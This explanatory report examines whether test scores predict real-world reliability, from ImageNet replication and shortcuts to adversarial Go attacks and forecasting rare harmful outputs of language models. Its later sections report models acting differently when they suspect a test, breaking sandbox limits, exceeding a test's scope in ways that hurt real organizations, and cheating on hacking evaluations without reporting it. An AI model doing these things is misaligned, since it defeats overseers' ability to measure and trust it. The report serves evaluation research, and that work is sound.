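Counting the faults each method finds can rank the methods, at least for the faults and programs in the study, but it treats all faults alike. In *Finding Faults*, Ciupa, Meyer and colleagues compared random tests, manual tests and user reports on the same software libraries, and concluded that the nature of the faults matters as well as their number. In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) object to average scores for a similar reason. When a driving system misidentifies an object, an average score counts the error the same whether the object is a can in the street or a pedestrian.

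The testing method that finds the most faults may not leave the most reliable program, even when all failures are equally serious. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a program with one large fault, which causes a failure in 1 percent of runs, and five small ones, which cause failures in 0.1 percent each. The program fails in 1.5 percent of runs. To reduce this to 1 percent, its developers must repair either the large fault or all five small ones.

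Two testers have six tests each, and the developers repair whatever they find. The random tester draws inputs at random from the conditions of use. The intuitive tester has excellent intuition about the five small faults and aims one test at each, with a 50 percent chance of finding it. The intuitive tester's sixth test has only a 1 percent chance of finding the large fault. The intuitive tester finds at least one fault 97 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the random tester, but reaches the target less often, 4.1 percent of the time compared with 5.8 percent. This is because the intuitive tester nearly always needs all five tests for small faults to succeed, while the random tester has six chances to find the large fault. On average, the intuitive tester still leaves a slightly better program, which fails in 1.24 percent of runs instead of 1.44 percent. If the chance of finding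 each small fault rises to 70 percent, the intuitive tester reaches the target 18 percent of the time.

This calculation requires a complete list of faults, which nobody has for real software. Reid's scores for his avionics system covered only the faults that someone had found. Testers also cannot infer the remaining failure rate from a set of deliberately chosen tests that now passes. Once developers have repaired the faults those tests exposed, passing them again shows mainly that the repairs worked.

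Hamlet and Taylor consider a program that passes one test in each of 100 classes of input. They calculate that this result, treated as roughly equivalent to passing 100 random tests, gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about once in 25 runs. Showing that it fails less than once in a million runs would still take millions of random tests, however cleverly the testers chose the debugging inputs.

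## Experiments on trained models that score well and then fail

Developers usually test a machine-learning component by scoring it on a held-out test set, which is a form of random testing. Suppose an image classifier gets 900 of 1,000 held-out images right. If the images are a random draw from the conditions of use, and nobody used them to build the model, the 95 percent error bar on its accuracy is about

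$$0.90\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.90\times 0.10}{1000}}=0.90\pm0.019$$

or 88.1 to 91.9 percent. Halving the error bar takes four times as many images. Similar arithmetic limits comparisons between models. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a test of language models with 899 questions, cannot reliably separate two models whose scores differ by less than about two points, or 18 questions.

The error bar accounts only for chance in which images were selected for the test. It also describes an average, which can be high for a useless model. In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, the philosopher Jonathan Vandenburgh (2023) points out that if 2 percent of patients have a disease, a model that almost never reports it will be right about 98 percent of the time. The error bar also doesn't apply to images selected in some other way, so researchers have run experiments to find out what happens to the score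 on such images.

### A new test set from the same source

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers used for about a decade to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a second test set as much like the original as they could. They took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and had paid workers check them under nearly the same instructions. Then they ran dozens of existing classifiers on both sets. A straight line through the results fitted well:

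$$\text{new accuracy}\approx 1.11\times\text{original accuracy}-20.2\text{ points}$$

| Model | Original test | New test | Value on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (best on the original) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.5% |

Most models lost between 11 and 14 points. With 10,000 images, chance explains at most about one point. Each extra point on the original test went with 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the models kept nearly the same ranking. This counts against the explanation that years of competition had tuned the models to the particular images in the original test, because the newest models should then have gained less on the new images than on the old ones.

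The remaining possible explanation was the images themselves. For each image, Recht and colleagues had measured the share of workers who selected it as an example of its category. The models scored on average 2.1 points above their original results on a test set built from the images with the highest shares, but 11.8 points below on one with shares matched to those of the original set. The images in both sets had correct labels and came from the same pool.

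However, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the matching was flawed. With only ten or so workers per image, the measured share is noisy. An image that seven in ten workers select may be one that only six in ten people would select. Such overestimates are more common in a raw pool, which has many doubtful images, than in an already filtered collection. The new images were therefore less clear-cut than their shares suggested. After Engstrom and colleagues measured the shares again and corrected for this bias, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points, give or take 1.5, remained unexplained.

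So most of the drop occurred because the test was harder than its makers intended. Anyone who relies on a score of 83 percent should still be cautious, because careful researchers trying to reproduce the conditions missed a difference worth about eight points. Someone choosing between two models would usually have picked the better one from the old scores.

This second kind of inference often works. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes the straight-line pattern, known as accuracy on the line, in many cases of distribution shift in computer vision. Once developers know the line for a new set of conditions, they can predict a model's score there from its original score. But they have to test some models in the new conditions to find the line.

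Newer models have also narrowed the gap. *LAION-C* (2025) introduces a harder test because older ones, including the ImageNet replication, have become less challenging for models trained on huge web image collections. These models may have learned to handle unfamiliar images, or they may have seen similar images in training. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current-generation models' confidence scores match their accuracy better on the replicated test set than on the original, while older models' scores match it less well. But all the architectures tested were much less accurate on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that researchers selected because an earlier classifier got them wrong.

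### Equal scores from different models

Two models with the same score may work the same way, or the test may be unable to distinguish them. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same data with the same code. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. The researchers did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier that had first been trained on 300 million images. They then tested all the copies on altered ImageNet images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

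| Test | ResNet-50, mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT, mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The average scores fell sharply, as was already known to happen. The new finding was the large standard deviation among copies of the same model. Copies of ResNet-50 that were nearly tied on ordinary images could easily be five points apart on pixelated ones. Choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not have helped, because D'Amour and colleagues found no reliable correlation between scores on ordinary and altered images. Scores on different kinds of alteration were not reliably correlated either,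 so a developer who cares about both blur and pixelation has to test for both.

The copies also made different mistakes. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 16 percent of ordinary images and 51 percent of ObjectNet images. For BiT, which was trained on more data, the figures were 6 and 25 percent. More training data therefore made the model better in every row of the table, but its copies still gave different answers.

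A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs using two cues, shape *s* and colour *c*. Each is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and in the training images they always agree. The model computes

$$f=w\,s+(1-w)\,c$$

and answers "cat" if *f* is positive. Since *s* and *c* are equal in every training image, *f* equals *s* whatever the value of *w*. All values of *w* therefore get a perfect score, both in training and on a held-out set drawn from the same images. Now suppose the colours are reversed, so that *c* = −*s*. Then *f* = (2*w* − 1)*s*, and the model is always right if *w* is above one half and always wrong if it is below. The data don't determine *w*, so the seed may.

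D'Amour and colleagues found the same kind of variation in models for medical use. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the seed in the last stage of training. The copies' scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data than on the standard test, and the smaller number of photographs did not easily explain the difference. Two copies' confidence estimates were almost equally accurate on the four familiar camera types but differed markedly in accuracy on the fifth. The evidence was weaker for a model that classifies skin conditions. Accuracy varied between copies within some skin types, but the variation was hard to attribute to chance for only one of the four types they checked. They call that result exploratory.

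In their language experiment, they trained 100 versions of a model that rates how similar two sentences are. Each version's ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. They then measured how closely each version's association of occupations with women matched the actual share of women in those occupations. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, a difference a developer would not have expected from the ordinary scores.

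*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites an estimate that 86 percent of medical-imaging classification papers have a greater than 5 percent chance of wrongly claiming that a new method beats an old one. That estimate ignores variation between random seeds. When this variation is included, more evidence is needed to support such a claim.

Models that differ in ability can also score equally because the test is too easy. *FrontierMat* (2026), a materials science test for language models, compares two Qwen models that score 94.8 and 94.9 percent on an older test, MaScQA, but are 18.7 points apart on the new questions. This problem is different from the one with seeds, and a harder test solves it, at least until models approach the maximum score again.

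### Shortcuts

In the cat and dog example, shape and colour were equally good cues. Sometimes the wrong cue works better than the right one on the developers' data, and then the trained model relies on it whatever the random seed. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut.

D'Amour and colleagues describe a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that, as Winkler and others reported in 2019, relied strongly on ink drawn on the skin. Doctors often draw these markings around a lesion they think is cancerous. The markings helped the network score well, since a doctor who could examine the patient may have known things that the photograph doesn't show. But the network is meant to help decide whether a lesion is cancerous, so in use there may be no ink yet. A held-out set from the same clinics would contain the same kind of markings, so relying on them would raise the network's score there too.

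Vandenburgh discusses a Covid-19 detector based on experiments by DeGrave and others. Developers trained it on chest X-rays of healthy patients from one public collection and infected patients from another. The model learned to tell the collections apart, partly by the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. Splitting the same images at random into training and test data can't reveal this, because the space predicts infection equally well in both. A test set of infected and healthy patients from one new hospital probably would have revealed it.

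One can measure the effect by building the shortcut on purpose. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model had to sort items into two classes. Shape alone gave the right class about 85 percent of the time. Colour agreed with the class in a share *p* of the training items, and in the test items it agreed only in a share 1 − *p*. As *p* rose from 0.5 to 0.98, training accuracy rose towards 99 percent and accuracy on the reversed test fell to 14 percent. A model that could use only shape stayed near 85 percent on both. By the usual measure it was the worse model by 14 points. (Colour alone would have given 2 percent on the reversed test, so the first model had not entirely ignored shape.)

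Sound classifiers have a similar weakness. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests models that learn a class of sound from one to five examples. Accuracy was highest when the background noise indicated the correct class. It fell when the noise indicated the wrong class, and fell further when backgrounds overlapped as much as possible between classes.

Shortcuts also explain some cases in which original scores fail to predict new ones. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods for predicting how accurate a model will be on shifted data. The methods failed on collections where a strong shortcut linked the classes to an irrelevant attribute. When the researchers instead divided a collection by category, creating groups without a strong shortcut, the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance averaged between 0.64 and 0.79. The ImageNet experiment that produced a straight line was therefore probably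 a favourable case, because its old and new images seem to have differed mainly in difficulty.

Newer and larger models still rely on shortcuts. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes this as quite common across machine-learning benchmarks, citing examples such as image backgrounds, rare words and clinicians' rules of thumb. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of models that take both images and text, warns that models with strong results on everyday photographs may do much worse on medical images, charts or unusual lighting. It also describes tests in which models often give the same answer after a small edit that should change it, such as swapping the colours of two objects or altering a number in a chart.

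In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers gave two vision-language models extra training on images with misleading cues, then tested them on kinds of misleading cue that the extra training had not included. The more kinds of cue the models had trained on, the better they did on the new kinds. But their accuracy on images without misleading cues fell. A background is often a useful cue (most cows do stand in fields), so a model that has learned to ignore it gets some images wrong that it would otherwise have got right. Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how often the cue is misleading in use.

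### Small changes that someone has chosen

Engineers can interpolate between two readings of a relief valve because its response to temperature is gradual. An image classifier may respond gradually to most small changes in an image but give a completely different answer after a particular one.

Consider a classifier that multiplies each number in an image by a weight and adds up the results. An image of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours has *n* = 196,608 numbers. Suppose all the weights have the same size *w*, some positive and some negative, and that a tester may change each number by at most a tiny amount ε. If the tester changes them up or down at random, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically moves by about

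$$\varepsilon w\sqrt{n}\approx 443\,\varepsilon w$$

If the tester instead raises every number that has a positive weight and lowers every number that has a negative one, all the effects add up:

$$\varepsilon w\,n=196{,}608\,\varepsilon w$$

The chosen change moves the total 443 times as far as a typical random one, though a person would see little difference between the two changes. A deep network is more complicated than one weighted sum, but it often behaves roughly like one when its input changes slightly. The network converts its totals into a label, so the label changes when a total crosses a threshold.

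This is why a classifier can seem quite stable when a tester adds random noise to a thousand images, even though an attacker can find a damaging change to nearly every one of them. Recht and colleagues note that attackers must tune their changes finely because models are much more robust to random ones. Developers can train a model on images altered by attacks, but this takes considerable computation and gives only partial protection against further small changes, and not necessarily any against other problems. When Recht and colleagues tested a model trained this way on their new version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, its accuracy lay almost exactly on the line for ordinary models.

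### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

The board game Go is a fair test of whether such weaknesses disappear in a system good enough at its task, because programs have played it far better than people for years and an opponent can make only legal moves. KataGo, the strongest freely available program, learned by playing against itself, so it had always trained against an opponent trying to beat it.

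In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to defeat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not look at its weights. Their first attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead), by getting it to end the game too early. They added a rule to block this method and trained again. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and treat the ring as safe when it was about to be captured. It won more than 97 percent of games when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman, and 72 percent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

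The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by reaching positions that KataGo evaluates wrongly and would seldom, if ever, have met in self-play. Wang and colleagues found that the attack also won games against other superhuman programs without further training, and that people could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked bot on a public server, according to *Human games*, a collection of the game records.

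Since the weakness is easy to describe and beginners can learn to avoid it, one would expect the repair to be easy. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to its training, and the original attacker could no longer beat it. But in *Beyond the Board*, Tseng and colleagues report training a new attacker that won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version, or 27 percent when KataGo searched 16 times as much. After the developer added positions from the new attacks too, another attacker won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, even with the larger search. Both attackers used rings, with variations in shape that a person would hardly consider important. A third attacker, which needed no ring, won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version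 at a modest search setting by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. It won less often when KataGo searched more.

For the second repair, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. This made attacks harder, and the final version lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. But the last attacker, trained with about a quarter of the computation used to train the defender, still won 42 percent of games at the larger search setting. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computation, won 81 percent of games at a modest search setting but only 4 percent of games when KataGo searched eight times as much.

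The third repair replaced the network's architecture with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The new program played at the level of top human players, but an attacker beat it in 78 percent of games. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a hybrid of the two architectures. Tseng and colleagues report that the hybrid was more robust on ring positions but still vulnerable.

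Tseng and colleagues conclude that it is easy to defend against any fixed attack but difficult to defend against attackers who can adapt. A program that withstands every known attack has therefore passed a weaker test than it may seem. A more informative test is to train a new attack against the finished program and see how much effort that takes.

Go programs still seemed to combine strength in ordinary play with this weakness in 2026. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. He played conventional Go, with a two-stone head start worth about 17 points and five hours of thinking time against KataGo's 20 seconds a move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). A month later the former champion Ke Jie, who lost all three of his games against AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream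 that people can now beat the strongest programs by playing in a deliberately foolish and chaotic way. He added that some can do so even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remarks are consistent with the earlier experiments, though they are not experimental evidence themselves.

### Possible failures and frequent ones

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the difficult conditions. They reversed the colours, used the most severe image alterations available, or used a great deal of computing time to train an opponent. One clear case proves that a model with a high score can fail in a certain way, but it doesn't show how often that failure will occur in use.

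Suppose a model is right on a share *A* of ordinary inputs and a share *B* of difficult ones, and that difficult inputs make up a share ε of those it meets. Its accuracy in use is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)A+\varepsilon B$$

With the simulated colour shortcut, *A* is about 99 percent and *B* is 14 percent. If one input in a hundred has a reversed colour, accuracy in use is 98 percent, and few users would notice the errors. If one in ten does, accuracy is 90.5 percent, and if half do, it is 56.5 percent. The experiment provides *A* and *B*, but ε has to be measured in the conditions of use. For the skin-lesion model, ε would be the share of lesions that no doctor has yet marked, which a clinic could count.

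When an opponent chooses the inputs, ε has no stable value to measure. Before 2022, an accurate estimate of how often KataGo lost to weak players would have been close to zero. That estimate became inaccurate once people knew about the ring attack, although KataGo had not changed.

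## Experiments on whether tests of language models predict behaviour in use

A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece at random, with probabilities that depend on the text so far. The same query can therefore get a thousand harmless answers and then a harmful one. Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, and people may then send it billions a day. By the 3/*p* rule, 1,000 harmless answers in a row show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than 3 in 1,000 answers are harmful. At that rate, a billion queries a day would produce three million harmful answers.

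### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query by measuring the probability that it produces a harmful answer, rather than recording whether one answer was harmful. They call this the query's elicitation probability and can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query. For one particular sentence, they can calculate it exactly from the model's own probabilities, which can reveal a chance of one in a million, or much less, without waiting for the sentence to appear.

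They then study how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries. Let *p*<sub>*n*</sub> be the elicitation probability that one query in *n* exceeds, so that *p*<sub>100</sub> marks off the top 1 percent. This is roughly the worst that a developer should expect among *n* queries. To extrapolate it, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

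A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22, and an even chance has 0.37. According to the statistical theory of extreme values, the top end of a large sample tends, under fairly general conditions, towards one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in nearly a straight line at high scores:

$$\ln\frac1n=a\,\psi_n+b,\qquad a<0$$

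Jones and colleagues assume that their queries follow this pattern. They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test, solve for ψ<sub>*n*</sub> at the much larger *n* they expect in use, and convert it back into a probability. Put together, these steps give

$$-\ln p_n=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

Since *a* is negative, every tenfold increase in *n* shrinks −ln *p*<sub>*n*</sub> by the same factor.

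For a toy forecast, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, *p*<sub>100</sub> is one in a million (10<sup>−6</sup>) and *p*<sub>1,000</sub> is one in 10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>). The line through these two points has *a* = −5.68 and *b* = −19.5. It predicts that each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by two thirds, the same factor as from −6 to −4.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Worst elicitation probability |
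|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.19 | 6.5% |

If the developers had asked each of the 1,000 queries once and read the answers, they would have had about a 0.1 percent chance of seeing a harmful answer. Averaged over the fitted curve, a random query has about a 1.3-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer. That makes the chance of at least one harmful answer about 12 percent in 100,000 queries and 74 percent in a million.

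More than nine tenths of that average comes from queries rarer than one in a thousand, which a test of this size would mostly not include. The forecast is also sensitive to the few points that determine the line. If *p*<sub>1,000</sub> had been about one in 30,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for the worst probability in 100,000 queries would be 0.3 percent instead of 1.7 percent.

### How accurate the forecasts were

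To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest probability that any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 others would elicit a particular output, mostly one specific harmful sentence. Of these forecasts, 72 percent were within a factor of ten of the true value. The figure was 86 percent when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000.

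The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Many of the true probabilities were so small that an error of this size would make no practical difference. How often the forecasts were too low matters more for safety. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method.

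A model can word harmful instructions in many ways, so one specific sentence is a poor stand-in for them. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time.

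The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action in multiple-choice questions, as they varied the instructions that set the model up for a particular job. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, the company's summary of the work, reports an average error of 0.05 in the worst probability, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was much smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18 respectively, when the test had not yet found any instructions under which the model preferred the bad action. Developers most need a forecast in those cases.

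None of these forecasts went more than about a thousandfold beyond the test, because checking a longer one would require generating millions or billions of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale too. Going from a thousand queries to a billion means extending a statistical pattern a millionfold. By comparison, an aircraft maker who measures flight loads up to 80 percent of the limit extrapolates only over the last fifth, and can use the laws of mechanics to do so.

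### Borrowing failures from an altered model

If a harmful answer is too rare to observe, testers can make a version of the model that gives it often and work back to the original. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do this with importance sampling. They sample answers *y* to a query from an unsafe version of the model and weight each harmful one by how likely the original was to produce it:

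$$P(\text{harm})=\mathbb E_{y\sim\text{altered}}\left[\frac{P_{\text{original}}(y)}{P_{\text{altered}}(y)}\,\mathbf 1(y\text{ is harmful})\right]$$

Suppose half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of these is 5,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original. The estimate is then ½ × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities of this size with 500 samples, and matched the results of ordinary sampling using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. The estimate can be too low if the original model gives some kind of harmful answer that the altered one almost never gives, because the sample will probably contain no answers of that kind.

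In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blended Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with a version altered to stop it refusing requests. At each step of an answer, they combined the two models' scores for the next piece of text, with a share α from the original. Once the rate of harmful answers was below 50 percent, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as α rose. Extending that line to α = 1 gives an estimate of the rate for the original model. For example, if a query gets a harmful answer 10 percent of the time at α = 0.6, 1 percent at 0.7 and 0.1 percent at 0.8, the estimate is one in 100,000.

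Pernice and Aranguri tested this on harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to pick out the requests it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling. However, this is a test of ranking, so a method that got every rate wrong by the same factor would do just as well. They add that the straight line is an observation and may not hold elsewhere.

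Both methods need an altered model in which the failure is common. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had looked for ways to estimate a failure's probability that might work even when nobody can produce an example of it. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes experiments on very small models, with one to four layers, in which the rare event was the output of one particular piece of text. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling, this time over inputs, gave the best estimates. A second approach fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and calculated how much of that distribution lay in the region that would produce the output. It did worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling.

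ARC nevertheless sees more promise in the second approach. A program that scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function produces each possible output about equally often, so the probability of a particular output is easy to estimate. But finding an input that produces that output is practically impossible, so a method that has to find examples would give an estimate of zero.

Each method depends on what people will ask in future. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, as the Go attackers did. Pernice and Aranguri suspect that the pattern in those forecasts may depend more on the mix of queries in a collection than on the randomness of a model's answers. If so, a new mix could require fitting a new line. Their method, like that of Angell and colleagues,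 estimates the risk of one query at a time and assumes nothing about the mix, so testers still have to supply the queries and judge how common they will be. ARC's experiments required a distribution of inputs that someone could write down exactly, with each piece of text independent of the others, and no real conversation meets those requirements.

### Recognizing a test

All of these estimates also assume that the model responds to a query in a test as it would in use. Volkswagen's emissions software detected laboratory tests because engineers had programmed it to, but a language model may detect tests without anyone having intended it, because it has learned from a great deal of text and tests have a recognizable style.

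To measure how recognizable tests are to a model, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and classify each as coming from a test or from real use. They also searched the reasoning it had written during that work for remarks about being in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) and for broader reasoning about how someone would check or score its work.

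| Record | Judged to be a test | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about checking or scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for exploiting flawed tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The model could identify nearly every test when asked, but its unprompted output mentioned the possibility of a test much less often. Its classifications seemed to depend largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model or seeking help with school assignments.

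Newer models more often raise the possibility that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models.

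The same article reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for running programs, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. How far this reassuring result applies to ordinary use depends on whether the model behaved differently when it suspected a test. If it suspected one in 96 percent of these runs, a figure taken from a different test, the overall rate of 3.1 percent would be compatible with any rate from zero to 78 percent in the remaining runs. Testers can narrow that range by counting the remaining runs separately, if there are enough of them and the model writes down its suspicions.

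### Behaving differently because of it

Noticing a test is harmless if the model behaves the same way regardless. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic allows the model to flag a suspected test but asks it to behave consistently, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether the model had treated an audit as a test and let this shape a real choice. The judge found strong evidence of this in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The same score could come from a model that becomes more careful when it suspects a test or from one that becomes careless, and cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change.

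Finding the direction requires an experiment that changes the model's belief about whether it is being tested but keeps the task the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The added line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, from 34 to 7 percent of runs. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, falling from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

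Researchers have also altered models' internal signals to change whether they believe they are being tested. An Anthropic system card, the report published with a model, describes suppressing a signal associated with being tested. According to a forum thread by Ivanov that quotes the result, misbehaviour rose moderately and the model mentioned tests less. Random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the result. In a talk summarized in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that removing awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. A March 2026 post on the OpenAI alignment blog treated it as established that this awareness had already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

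Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models working as agents on long, multi-step tasks responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six made the right decision less often in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a mistaken idea of the test's purpose.

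Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and telling them an incorrect one lowered it. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of skill might ignore a warning that it would have heeded in a real project. The effect of naming the objective may also explain peralice's result, since a line about measuring "agent behaviour" comes close to doing so.

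Models can also behave much worse while believing that nothing is real. In July 2026, AISI tested how well Mythos 5 could find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. That is 21 percent, with a 95 percent range of about 11 to 35 percent if the runs were independent.

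Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The stated belief may therefore have been more of an excuse than a cause. They found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning.

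Recognition raises some scores and lowers others, so testers can't correct for it by adding a few points to every score. They have to measure its effect for each model and each kind of test.

### Cheating in evaluations

A model can also get a good score by breaking the rules. AISI's hacking tests end when the model submits a hidden string of letters and numbers. An outcome test checks only that string, which is the same whether the model solved the problem or cheated. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined in 2026 tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. AISI counted the attempts with an automated monitor that may miss some, so its rates are lower bounds.

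More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter a good deal. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they did not reliably report the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model's persistent attempts to get around the problem set off a security alert but did no damage.

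AISI therefore has people review the transcripts behind every capability score it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge no cheating has inflated those scores. The review is slow, and AISI expects it to become harder if models cheat in less visible ways.

### Training on cases like the test

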